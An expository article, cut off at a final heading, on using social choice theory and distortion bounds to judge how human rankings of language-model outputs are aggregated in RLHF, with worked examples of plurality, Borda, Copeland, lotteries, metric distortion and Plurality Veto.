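# Aggregating human rankings of AI outputs into one chosen response: welfare loss and error

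## From raters' comparisons to one chosen response

Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of their outputs. A rater reads a prompt and two or more candidate responses, and marks which one is better. Raters often disagree, but the finished model has to give some response, so some preferences have to prevail over others in training. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work that applies this theory to training AI systems.

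Much of that work addresses the problem that a comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how much she prefers it. Two groups can therefore give identical answers even though the best response for one group is bad for the other. Researchers measure the possible loss as *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit available and the average benefit obtained.

### What raters do and what the data keep

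Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each task gave OpenAI between 6 and 36 comparisons to train on. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers, and the contractors had to infer from the text alone what the customer had wanted.

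The raw data sometimes include strength of preference. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale, which runs from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no tie. But Anthropic's researchers reduced each answer on the eight-point scale to a binary label before training on it, and others have done the same. Lambert also points out that the preferred response need only be better than the ones shown beside it, so all of them may be wrong.

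*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for not asking raters for numbers outright, the seemingly obvious remedy: people find it much easier to compare options than to put a number on each, and they may not know their own numbers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The dominant way to train on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the InstructGPT version it has three steps.

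1. Contractors write good answers to some of the prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. The result is the *reference policy*. A policy, in this usage, is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible response to a prompt.
2. The developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on the comparisons. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that raters prefer.
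3. The developers adjust the language model so that its responses earn high rewards. They subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy drifts from the reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Theorists often replace it with a fixed limit, a *KL budget*.

The second step rests on a statistical model of how people answer, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Write u(x) for the value that a rater places on response x. The model gives the chance that she prefers x to y as

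P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in value into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal values give one half. The number β sets how closely her answers follow her values. When β is near 0, she picks each response about half the time, whatever their values. At β = 5, she picks the better response about 62 percent of the time when the difference is 0.1, and about 99 percent of the time when it is 1. At β = 50, even a difference of 0.1 gives 99 percent, so how often she picks the better response is almost no guide to how much better she finds it.

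To fit the reward model, the developers look for a reward function r that minimizes the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the recorded pairs. A pair adds a large loss when the rejected response has the higher reward. The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set a zero point by hand.

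This fit pools all the raters' comparisons into one function. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use the term "mythical user" for the imaginary person whose preferences it would describe. If raters share the same values and differ only through noise, the function estimates those values. If they want different things, it is a compromise, and with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model it ranks the responses exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The third step can then magnify a small mistake because, as Halpern and colleagues observe, even a slight gap in reward moves a lot of probability from one response to another when the penalty is weak.

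### Utility, cost and welfare

To judge whether the compromise is good, theorists assume that each rater has a *utility* for each response, a number measuring how good it is for her. The training method is not given these numbers. The *welfare* of a response is its average utility over all raters. Some authors use the sum, which leads to the same choice. Others start from *costs*, which measure how bad a response is for each rater, and look for the response with the lowest average cost. In one common version, a rater's cost is the distance between her position and the response's in a space of opinions. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) describes both the utility and cost versions.

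An aggregation rule takes rankings or comparisons and returns either one response or a *lottery*, a probability distribution from which the system draws its response. Lotteries suit language models, which usually sample their answers. The welfare of a lottery is the average welfare of its draws.

Averaging assumes that a unit of utility means the same for every rater. Many economists, following Lionel Robbins, have doubted that anyone can compare utility between people, while John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen defended at least rough comparisons. Work on distortion assumes utilities are comparable and fixes a scale. Gölz and colleagues, for instance, keep every utility between 0 and 1. Averages also ignore how benefits are distributed among raters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, though someone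 who cares about equality would choose the first.

Welfare differs from a *win rate*, the share of raters, or of recorded comparisons, that favour one response over another. Developers usually report win rates. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, but this figure does not measure how large the improvement was in each case.

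### One set of rankings, two winners

Suppose 100 raters judge three responses to a request for code. Response A is the bare code, B is the code with a short explanation, and C is a long tutorial with the code somewhere inside it. Fifty-five raters are experienced programmers and rank the responses A, B, C. The other 45 are beginners and rank them B, C, A.

*Plurality* picks the response that the most raters rank first. Here that is A, with 55 first places.

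The *Copeland rule* picks the response that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 100 to 0, so Copeland also picks A. A response that beats every other by majority, as A does, is a *Condorcet winner*. Copeland always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The *Borda score* of a response is its average win rate against an opponent drawn from the other responses. If both opponents are equally likely, B scores (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725 and wins. The traditional Borda count gives the same order. Each rater awards 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her third, and B gets 145 of a possible 200 points.

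| Response | First places | Majority wins | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 2 | 0.55 |
| B | 45 | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.225 |

Borda and Condorcet began the dispute over such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists current defenders of both sides. Supporters of A can argue that it would win a majority vote against any rival. Supporters of B can reply that every rater places B first or second, whereas 45 raters place A last. A difficulty for B's supporters is that B's victory depends on C, which no rater ranks above B. Without C, Borda reduces to a majority vote and A wins. Even with C present, the outcome depends on which pairs the raters see. If A is the opponent in more than about 82 percent of B's comparisons, B's score falls below A's 0.55 and A wins.

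Voting rules can disagree even more than this. Singh's (2026) *Voting Rules*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, has an example with 100 voters and five alternatives in which plurality, Borda and instant-runoff voting each elect a different alternative, and a fourth alternative is the Condorcet winner.

Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preference is therefore cyclic, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

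### The same rankings with different utilities

We can assign utilities to the 100 raters in two ways. In case one, the programmers hardly mind a short explanation, and the beginners can't use bare code. In case two, the programmers want to paste the output straight into a program, so any surrounding text makes it useless to them, and the beginners can use bare code nearly as well as anything else. The utilities are listed in the order A, B, C.

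| | Majority (55) | Minority (45) | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Welfare of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case one | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.945 | 0.225 |
| Case two | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 1, 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.45 | 0.4275 |

In case one the welfare of B is 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.945, far above A's 0.55. In case two A is the better response by an even wider margin. The rankings are the same in both. (The programmers in case two value B and C equally, but a strict ranking forces them to put one above the other. A utility of 0.001 for B would make the preference real and barely change the averages.)

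An aggregation rule that receives only these rankings must return the same output in both cases. Plurality and Copeland return A, which is the best response in case two but loses over 40 percent of the available welfare in case one. Borda returns B, which is the best response in case one but loses more than half of the available welfare in case two. Borda's choice in case one does not reflect the intensity of preferences, since it picks B from these rankings whatever the utilities are. A lottery that draws A or B with equal probability has welfare 0.7475 in case one and 0.7025 in case two. In both cases this is below the best response but well above the worse of the two, which is the basic reason lotteries matter in this subject.

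The same problem can arise with only two responses. In an example from Anshelevich and colleagues, half the raters value both responses at about 0.5 but slightly prefer the first, and the other half value the second at 1 and the first at 0. The votes are tied, but the second response has about three times the welfare of the first.

### Missing strength and faulty data

So far we have assumed that the rankings are complete and accurate, and that they come from everyone concerned. Real data fall short of this, which causes a second kind of loss with different remedies.

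Suppose the 100 raters represent a large population with the same 55/45 split, and a developer asks only 11 people drawn at random. About 37 percent of the time, a majority of those 11 will prefer B to A, the reverse of the population's majority. With 1,001 people, the chance is below one in a thousand. Asking more raters therefore reduces this error, but it doesn't help the developer tell case one from case two, because the true share is 55 percent in both. In case one, sampling error can even reduce the welfare loss, because a developer whose small sample favors B will choose the better response by luck.

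Gölz and colleagues define distortion in the limit of unlimited comparisons, where only the missing information can reduce welfare. They separately bound how fast a finite sample approaches that limit.

Even a large sample can mislead if the raters differ from the people the model will serve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, not with human values in any broader sense. Their reward models predicted contractors' choices with 72.4 percent accuracy for groups included in training and 69.6 percent for a group left out. Raters also have biases that distort their answers, such as the preferences Lambert lists for long responses, flattery and good openings. A larger sample of people with the same biases would reduce random variation but leave this error in place.

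It is often hard to tell from the data how much of the disagreement is error. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of their disagreements must be slips and near-ties, and some may come from people who want different things from a model. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, standard reward modelling treats conflicting answers as noisy readings of a common standard. If they are, the right response is to collect more data so that the errors average out. If the raters instead want different things, as the programmers and beginners do, averaging settles a conflict between their interests without measuring what either side stands to lose.

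## Welfare loss when utilities are unrestricted, 2006–2024

Social choice theorists traditionally compared voting rules by listing properties a good rule should have. Shah (2026) recounts in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* that no single property proved convincing on its own, and that asking for several together often led to proofs that no rule has them all. In 2006 Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a numerical test instead. They treated voting as what computer scientists call an approximation problem, in which an algorithm can't always find the best answer and researchers measure how far short it can fall. The obstacle in voting is that the utilities are missing, rather than the usual limit on computing time.

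The early work concerned software agents, which can calculate their own utilities exactly. Caragiannis and Procaccia explain that such agents might still vote because reporting a full utility function can take more communication than a system allows, and a vote is much shorter. Later researchers applied the same measure of welfare loss to people.

### The formal definition

Take m responses and one ranking from each rater, and write W(x) for the welfare of response x. An assignment of utilities is *consistent* with the rankings if no rater has a higher utility for a response that she ranks lower. Ties are allowed. The distortion of x on these rankings is

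dist(x) = sup [ max_y W(y) / W(x) ],

where the supremum runs over all consistent, non-negative utilities. For a lottery that draws x with probability p(x), the expected welfare Σ p(x)W(x) replaces W(x) in the denominator. The distortion of an aggregation rule is the largest distortion of its output over all possible rankings of m responses by any number of raters.

In the previous section's example of 55 programmers and 45 beginners, suppose that each rater's utilities for the three responses sum to one. If the rule picks A, the worst case is that the programmers value all three responses equally, at 1/3, while the beginners care only about B. Then W(B) is 0.633 and W(A) is 0.183, a ratio of 3.45. If the rule picks B, the worst case is that the programmers care only about A while the beginners value all three responses equally, which gives a ratio of 4.67. A lottery that draws A about 52.5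 percent of the time and B otherwise has a distortion of only 1.60. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, shows that linear programming can efficiently find the best lottery for any given set of rankings.

### Why utilities need a common scale

Without the condition that utilities sum to one, the ratio would be of little use because it would have no finite bound. Multiplying one rater's utilities by a million leaves her ranking unchanged but lets her outweigh everyone else. If two raters disagree about which of two responses is better, then whichever response the rule picks, the rater who preferred the other one might have the enormous utilities.

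Lotteries fare only slightly better. Boutilier and colleagues consider rankings in which each of the m responses is some rater's first choice. Any lottery must draw some response with probability at most 1/m, and the rater who ranks that response first may be the only one who cares about the outcome, so the distortion can be about m. Using the rankings therefore gives essentially no better worst-case guarantee than drawing every response with equal probability, which picks the best response with probability 1/m and so has a distortion of at most m.

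The usual remedy is the *unit-sum* assumption used in the example. Boutilier and colleagues describe it as giving each person an equal pool of "utility points" to distribute. Others set each rater's highest utility to 1 (*unit-range*), or let every utility be either 0 or 1 with at least one 1 (*approval*). Costs defined as distances need no such rescaling because distances in a shared space already have a common unit.

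The unit-sum assumption, that each rater's utilities add up to 1, ignores real differences between raters. A rater who would be delighted with any of ten responses and a rater who would find all ten useless both get a utility of 0.1 for each. Gölz and colleagues make the weaker assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1. With exact rankings, this wouldn't be enough to bound the welfare loss, because all raters but one could still have utilities close to zero. The bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove also depend on noise in the raters' answers.

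### Choosing a single response

Under unit-sum with m responses, the best distortion that any deterministic rule can guarantee grows in proportion to m² (Θ(m²)), and plurality achieves it. Caragiannis and Procaccia proved the upper bound. The plurality winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the raters. Each of these raters divides a total utility of 1 among the m responses, so she values her favorite at 1/m or more. The winner's welfare is therefore at least 1/m². No response can have welfare above 1, so the ratio is at most m².

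For the other direction, Anshelevich and colleagues sketch a set of rankings on which every deterministic rule can choose badly. Each of m − 2 responses is the first choice of one small group of raters, and the groups are equal in size. The two remaining responses, Y and Z, are nobody's first choice, but half the raters rank Y second and the other half rank Z second.

- If the rule picks Y or Z, the raters may care only about their first choices, and the winner is worth nothing.
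- If the rule picks some group's first choice, that group may be indifferent among all m responses, while everyone outside it gives the winner zero. The winner's welfare is then 1/(m(m − 2)). Suppose the group ranked Y second. The half who ranked Z second may value Z at 1/2, which makes Z's welfare at least 1/4 and the ratio at least m(m − 2)/4.

Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) point out in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* that plurality uses only first choices, yet no deterministic rule improves on the order of growth of its welfare loss by using complete rankings. Asking raters to rank responses below their first choice therefore doesn't help here.

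The m² bound depends on the choice of scale. If each rater's favorite is worth 1, the plurality winner has welfare of at least 1/m, and the same argument gives a bound of m.

### An instance that defeats Borda and Copeland

Plurality is safe in this sense because a group of raters always ranks its winner first, and unit-sum guarantees that they get some utility from it. Borda and Copeland can pick a response that no rater ranks first. Suppose three raters ask for a sorting function without naming a programming language. The model writes versions in Python, Java and Rust, and a fourth response in pseudocode, which describes the steps informally and can't be run on a computer.

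| Rater | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Python | Pseudocode | Java | Rust |
| 2 | Java | Pseudocode | Rust | Python |
| 3 | Rust | Pseudocode | Python | Java |

The Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places, so pseudocode gets 6 points and each of the other responses gets 4. Pseudocode also beats every other response by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner.

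If each rater's utilities, from first place to fourth, are 0.994, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, pseudocode has welfare 0.003 and each of the programs has about 0.332, roughly 111 times as much. The ratio grows without limit as more of each rater's utility moves to her first choice, and it is infinite at 1, 0, 0, 0. Borda therefore has unbounded distortion, as does every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, including Copeland. On these rankings, plurality has a three-way tie among the programs and picks one of them, and its distortion is at most 6.3.

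The same rankings are consistent with utilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Pseudocode is then the best response, with three times the welfare of any program.

### What a lottery can guarantee

Lotteries reduce the order of growth from m² to √m, and Boutilier and colleagues proved that they can't do better. If the raters are split into √m equal groups, each with a different first choice, any lottery must draw at least one of these first choices with probability at most 1/√m. The group that favors that response may care about nothing else, while all the other raters are indifferent. With 100 responses and ten groups, that response then has welfare 0.109 and every other response has 0.009. The lottery draws it at most a tenth of the time, so the lottery's expected welfare is at most 0.019, less than a fifth of the best available.

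Boutilier and colleagues gave a simple lottery that comes close to this limit. Half the time it picks a response uniformly at random, and otherwise it picks one with probability proportional to its *harmonic score*, for which each rater gives 1 point to her first choice, 1/2 to her second, 1/3 to her third and so on. The score works because a rater who ranks a response in place k can value it at no more than 1/k, since the k − 1 responses above it are worth at least as much to her and her values sum to one. A response with a low score therefore can't have high welfare, so the uniform draw does reasonably well by comparison. If a response has a high score, the second draw picks it often. Balancing the two cases gives a distortion of at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

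Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, removed the logarithm with their *Stable Lottery Rule*. Half the time, it too draws from all responses equally. The other half, it draws a committee of √m responses from a *stable* distribution, then picks a member of that committee at random. A distribution is stable if, for any response y, the expected share of raters who prefer y to every committee member is below 1/√m.

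Such a distribution always exists. In the proof, an opponent draws y from any distribution. If the committee members come from the same distribution, y is one of √m + 1 interchangeable draws, so the chance that a given rater likes it strictly best is at most 1/(√m + 1). The minimax theorem for two-player games then shows that a single distribution over committees meets the requirement for every y.

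To bound the distortion, let S be the expected welfare of the committee draw and U the expected welfare of the equal draw.

1. If a rater does not prefer y to the whole committee, some member is at least as good for her as y. If she does, she loses at most 1. The members' combined welfare is therefore, on average, at least W(y) − 1/√m.
2. The committee draw picks one of √m members at random, so √m · S ≥ W(y) − 1/√m.
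3. Unit-sum gives U ≥ 1/m, which means that 1/√m ≤ √m · U.
4. Together these give S + U ≥ W(y)/√m. The rule's welfare is half of S + U, so its distortion is at most 2√m.

The same bound holds under the unit-range and approval assumptions. Ebadian and colleagues also note that Boutilier and colleagues' argument gives a lower bound of √m/2 for unit-sum utilities, so the Stable Lottery Rule is within a factor of four of the best possible.

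### Very many responses

| Responses (m) | Any single-response rule: at least | Plurality: at most | Any lottery rule: at least | Stable Lottery Rule: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 2,450 | 10,000 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | about 250 billion | 1 trillion | 500 | 2,000 |

A language model can produce far more than a million different responses to a prompt. If m counts all of them, even the best lottery has a guarantee close to zero. The guarantee is meaningful if m counts only the four to nine responses that an InstructGPT contractor ranked, but then it applies only relative to the other responses on that list.

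Counting responses is also awkward because many of them are near-copies. A thousand rewordings of one answer multiply m by a thousand without giving raters any real new choice, and under unit-sum each rater must divide her utility among them. The number of ways in which responses differ might be a more natural measure of size. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) takes this approach and assumes that utilities are linear in d features of a response. Plurality then has a distortion of order min(n, m) · d, where n is the number of raters, and no deterministic rule can do better than order d². This replaces one factor of m with d, but plurality's bound still grows with n when there are many responses.

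Gölz and colleagues argue that the loss grows with m because rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. If the noise in people's answers varies with preference strength in the right way, the frequencies of those answers carry some of this information, and the loss can be bounded independently of m. A few direct questions about utilities can also reduce the loss.

### The dispute over worst cases

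Taken literally, the deterministic results imply that plurality is better than Borda and Copeland, a conclusion few voting theorists would accept. Plurality discards most of each ranking, and similar options split their support, a problem called the *spoiler effect*. If the developer in the earlier example adds a copy of A with different variable names, the 55 programmers might divide 28 to 27 between the two versions, and B would win with 45 first places. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, say that such counterintuitive results have limited the theory's influence on the design of real voting systems. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model the least practical of the three they study.

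One alternative still considers the worst case but measures loss as a difference instead of a ratio. The *regret* of a response is the welfare of the best response minus its own. In the sorting example, with utilities that sum to one, pseudocode can fall short of the best response by at most 1/3, whereas any of the three programs can fall short by 4/9. So Borda's choice has the smaller worst-case regret, even though its distortion on those rankings is infinite. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. If every response were worth an extra 1 to every rater, the infinite ratio would become 1.33, but the regret would stay the same. This matters for AI training because Bradley–Terry comparisons can't determine the zero point. Regret still needs a common scale, and a regret of 0.1 may be trivial or serious depending on how much welfare was available.

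The other alternative is to average over likely utilities. On *social utility efficiency*, a measure from the 1970s and 1980s, a rule scores 100 percent if it always picks the best response and 0 percent if it does no better on average than a random pick. In 2025 Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit used a variant of this measure to compare 36 voting methods in simulated elections where voters and candidates had positions in a space of opinions. Borda and the methods that elect Condorcet winners did best, and plurality did significantly worse.

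Boutilier and colleagues also show that Borda maximizes expected welfare among all rules if each rater's utility for each response is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With m responses, the one a rater ranks in place k then has expected utility (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1). These values fall in equal steps, as Borda points do, which is why Borda is optimal here. With four responses the values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and pseudocode has expected welfare 0.6, compared with 0.467 for each program. But the assumption makes every ranking equally likely and every rater independent of the others, which Boutilier and colleagues call unrealistic.

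Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that their bounds hold for any utilities. An average, they point out, depends on a prior, a probability distribution over utilities that someone has to choose. No amount of ranking data can determine which prior is right, and the two cases from the previous section show how much the choice can matter. If case one and case two are equally likely, A has an efficiency of 45 percent and B has 29 percent. If case one is more than about 56 percent likely, B is better.

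This reply supports worst-case bounds as limits on what rankings alone can guarantee. It is a much weaker argument for using plurality, because plurality's advantage depends on the unit-sum scale and on measuring loss by a ratio. A developer who wants to rely on averages needs evidence about utilities beyond the rankings. Boutilier and colleagues' third model uses a sample of actual utilities to choose a scoring rule. In their experiments, on simulated preferences and one real data set, the learned rules and Borda both had very low expected distortion.

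## Costs treated as distances, 2015–2023

When raters' utilities can take almost any form, rankings of many responses guarantee very little about the welfare of the chosen response. In 2015, Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl borrowed an assumption from political science in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. They treated raters and responses as points in one space, and a rater's cost for a response as the distance between the two. Although raters report only rankings and the distances are unknown, some familiar rules then always pick a response whose average cost is within a small constant factor of the lowest, no matter how many responses there are.

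### Raters and responses in one space

In models of elections, the distance between a voter and a candidate represents how far apart their beliefs are, or how many issues they disagree on. For model outputs, a rater's point would be her ideal response, and the dimensions might include length, technical level, tone and political slant. A plainly wrong response would lie far from every rater's point. The developer doesn't have to name the dimensions or know how many there are, because the guarantees hold for every space that fits the rankings.

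The only requirement is the *triangle inequality*, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Write d(i, x) for rater i's cost for response x. One detour from rater i to response x goes through another response y and another rater j, so

d(i, x) ≤ d(i, y) + d(j, y) + d(j, x).

When costs are distances, two raters who both have low costs for the same response must also have similar costs for any other response. Under the unit-sum assumption, one rater's utilities do not constrain another's.

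Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the assumption excludes no rankings. To see why, let each rater's costs rise in equal steps from 1 for her first choice to 2 for her last. Any three of these costs add up to at least 3, so the inequality holds whatever the rankings are. Anshelevich and colleagues also showed that rankings almost never identify the best response. Any response might have the lowest average cost unless every rater prefers the same alternative to it. In the example of 55 programmers and 45 beginners, this rules out only C, the long tutorial, because all 100 raters prefer B to it.

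### What a vote share implies about cost

Suppose a share w of the raters prefers response a to response b. Let D be the distance between a and b, and let cost(x) be the average cost of x.

1. A rater who prefers a has a cost for a no higher than her cost for b. Any other rater can reach a through b, so a costs her at most D more than b does. On average, cost(a) ≤ cost(b) + (1 − w)D.
2. For a rater who prefers a, D is at most d(i, a) + d(i, b), which is at most 2d(i, b). Her cost for b is therefore at least D/2. These raters make up a share w of the total, so cost(b) ≥ wD/2, or D ≤ 2cost(b)/w.
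3. Putting the second result into the first gives cost(a) ≤ (2/w − 1) cost(b).

If many raters prefer response a to response b, and a is far from b, then b's total distance from the raters can't be very small. The total distance for a is at most equal to b's when everyone prefers a, three times b's when half the raters do, and five times b's when a third do. A Condorcet winner's total distance is therefore at most three times that of the best response.

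In the 55/45 example, A costs at most 2/0.55 − 1 = 2.64 times as much as B, and B costs at most 2/0.45 − 1 = 3.44 times as much as A. Both limits can be reached with A and B two units apart and C at the same point as B. If the beginners are at B and the programmers are halfway between A and B, the average cost is 1.45 for A and 0.55 for B. If the programmers are at A and the beginners are halfway, the average cost is 0.45 for A and 1.55 for B. Since C can never have a lower cost than B, the distortions of A and B on these rankings are 2.64 and 3.44. Under unit-sum, they were 3.45 and 4.67.

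The change is larger in the sorting-function example, where pseudocode was every rater's second choice and had infinite distortion. Two of the three raters prefer pseudocode to any given program, so its cost is at most twice that of the best program. Some of this improvement comes from measuring costs instead of utilities, rather than from the triangle inequality. Suppose each rater has a cost of 0 for her favorite program and 1 for everything else. The average cost is then 1 for pseudocode and 2/3 for each program, a ratio of 1.5. The same tastes, written as utilities of 1 and 0, gave the infinite ratio.

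Plurality, which had the best guarantee of any deterministic rule under unit-sum, does badly when costs are distances. Its winner is the first choice of at least 1/m of the raters, which gives a factor of at most 2m − 1, and Anshelevich and colleagues showed that the worst case reaches this limit. For example, if there are 99 near-copies of a good answer and first choices divide evenly among them, one quite different answer can win with just over 1 percent of the vote, even though its total distance from the raters is almost 199 times that of a copy.

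Borda has the same worst-case distortion. With m responses, a rater who prefers b to a gives b at least one more point than a, and a rater who prefers a gives it at most m − 1 more points than b, so a can win even if as few as 1/m of the raters prefer it to b. Instant-runoff voting has a lower worst-case distortion, which Skowron and Elkind showed grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of m.

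### Why a single choice can't guarantee less than 3

Two raters and two responses are enough to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee a bound lower than three times the minimum total cost. Suppose one rater prefers a, the other prefers b, and the rule picks b. The first rater may be exactly at a, while the second is almost halfway between the two responses and only just prefers b. If a and b are two units apart, the raters' costs are 0 and about 1 for a, and 2 and about 1 for b, so the total cost of b is about three times that of a. If the rule picks a, the mirror image of this arrangement gives the same ratio.

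No tie-breaking method helps, because the rankings don't show which rater is nearly indifferent. Adding more responses doesn't help either, since they might all be far away. Shah points out that a coin flip between a and b would have an expected cost only twice that of the better response in both arrangements.

Picking the majority's favorite of two responses guarantees that its total distance from the raters is at most 3 times the smallest possible. When there are more than two responses, there may be no Condorcet winner (a response that beats each of the others in a majority vote), and researchers spent five years working out how this affects the guarantee.

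### From 5 to 3

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that the Copeland rule has a distortion of at most 5. Suppose Copeland picks a, but a majority prefers b. Then some response c must beat b and lose to a. Otherwise b would beat a and everything that a beats, so b would have more wins than a. Because w is at least half in each majority, the 2/w − 1 bound gives a factor of at most 3 for a against c and another for c against b, or 9 in total. Analyzing all three responses together lowers the bound to 5.

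- At least half the raters prefer c to b, and each of them has a cost of at least E/2 for b.
- At least half prefer a to c. For each of them, D ≤ d(i, a) + d(i, b) ≤ d(i, c) + d(i, b) ≤ 2d(i, b) + E, so b costs her at least (D − E)/2.
- A rater in both groups prefers a to b, so b costs her at least D/2, which is the sum of the other two amounts.

Averaging over all raters gives cost(b) ≥ D/4. If E is larger than D, the first group alone gives this bound. Choosing a instead of b adds at most D to any rater's cost, so cost(a) ≤ cost(b) + D ≤ 5cost(b).

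Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, trace Copeland's rule to the 13th-century philosopher Ramon Llull and note that it still has the best guarantee among deterministic rules that predate this line of research.

Anshelevich and colleagues conjectured that some rule would achieve a distortion of 3, and thought it might be *ranked pairs*. That rule accepts majority victories from largest to smallest, skips any that would complete a cycle, and picks the response with no accepted victory against it. Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala ruled out ranked pairs by showing that its distortion is at least 5, and Kempe later showed that its distortion grows with the square root of m.

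The first improvement on 5 came from Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*. Copeland treats a 51–49 win like a 90–10 win, whereas their rule uses the vote shares, though nothing else from the rankings. It picks a response a that meets at least one of two conditions against every other response b:

- at least 38.2 percent of the raters prefer a to b;
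- for some third response c, at least 38.2 percent prefer a to c and at least 61.8 percent prefer c to b.

Munagala and Wang proved that such a response always exists. The first condition limits the factor to 2/0.382 − 1, or about 4.24 (exactly 2 + √5), and a longer version of the Copeland argument gives the same limit for the second condition. Requiring a larger share in the first condition would lower its bound but raise the second condition's. The two bounds are equal at these thresholds, which come from the golden ratio.

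They also found a condition that would guarantee 3. A computer search found a response that met it in every small case they tried, but they couldn't prove that one always exists. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that some response always meets an even stricter condition. Their rule, *Plurality Matching*, picks a response a for which we can assign each rater i a partner j, possibly herself, so that i likes a at least as much as j's favorite response and each rater is a partner exactly once. The guarantee follows in three steps.

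1. Rater i's cost for a is no more than her cost for j's favorite.
2. For any response b, she can reach j's favorite by going through b and then j. That route has length d(i, b) + d(j, b) + d(j, j's favorite). The last part is at most d(j, b), because j likes nothing better than her favorite. So d(i, a) ≤ d(i, b) + 2d(j, b).
3. Average over all raters. Since everyone is a partner exactly once, the average of d(j, b) is also cost(b), and cost(a) ≤ 3cost(b).

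The same argument gives a better guarantee, a factor of 2 + α, when each rater's favorite response is at most α times as far from her as any other response, with α below 1. The factor is therefore close to 2 if the list includes an almost perfect response for each rater. Gkatzelis and colleagues also proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor lower than 2 + α when the number of responses is large.

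### Plurality Veto

Plurality Matching needs an algorithm to search for suitable partners, and its existence proof is intricate. In *Plurality Veto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2022) found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee.

1. Give each response one point for every rater who ranks it first.
2. Take the raters one at a time, in any order. Each removes one point from the response she likes least among those that still have points.
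3. The response that loses the last point wins.

In the 55/45 example, A starts with 55 points, B with 45 and C with none. The programmers rank C last, but C has no points, so they take points from B. The beginners take points from A. If the programmers go first, the first 45 of them remove all of B's points, and the other ten have to take points from A. The beginners then remove A's last 45 points, so A wins.

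A wins in any other order too, because the beginners can remove only 45 of its 55 points and no programmer takes a point from A while B has any left. By the same reasoning, a response that more than half the raters rank first always wins.

The rule guarantees 3 because it produces the assignment that Plurality Matching requires, so the three-step proof applies. The eventual winner still has points at each rater's turn, so each rater takes a point from a response she likes no better than the winner. By the end, each response has lost exactly as many points as it had first places. We can therefore pair each rater with someone who ranks first the response she took a point from, using each rater as a partner exactly once.

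The sorting-function example shows some weaknesses of the rule. Pseudocode is the Condorcet winner, but it can't win because it starts with no points. Each program starts with one point, and each rater ranks a different program last, so the program that the final rater ranks last wins. The factor of 3 still holds, but few people would defend choosing a response this way.

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2023), in *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion*, removed the dependence on order by letting all raters reduce the scores at the same time and at the same rate. The three programs then run out of points together. Any rule that treats all raters alike and all responses alike will sometimes produce ties. The guarantee depends on exact rankings. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, report that the distortion of the original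 rule grows with the number of responses when raters' answers are noisy.

### Whether distances fit preferences about outputs

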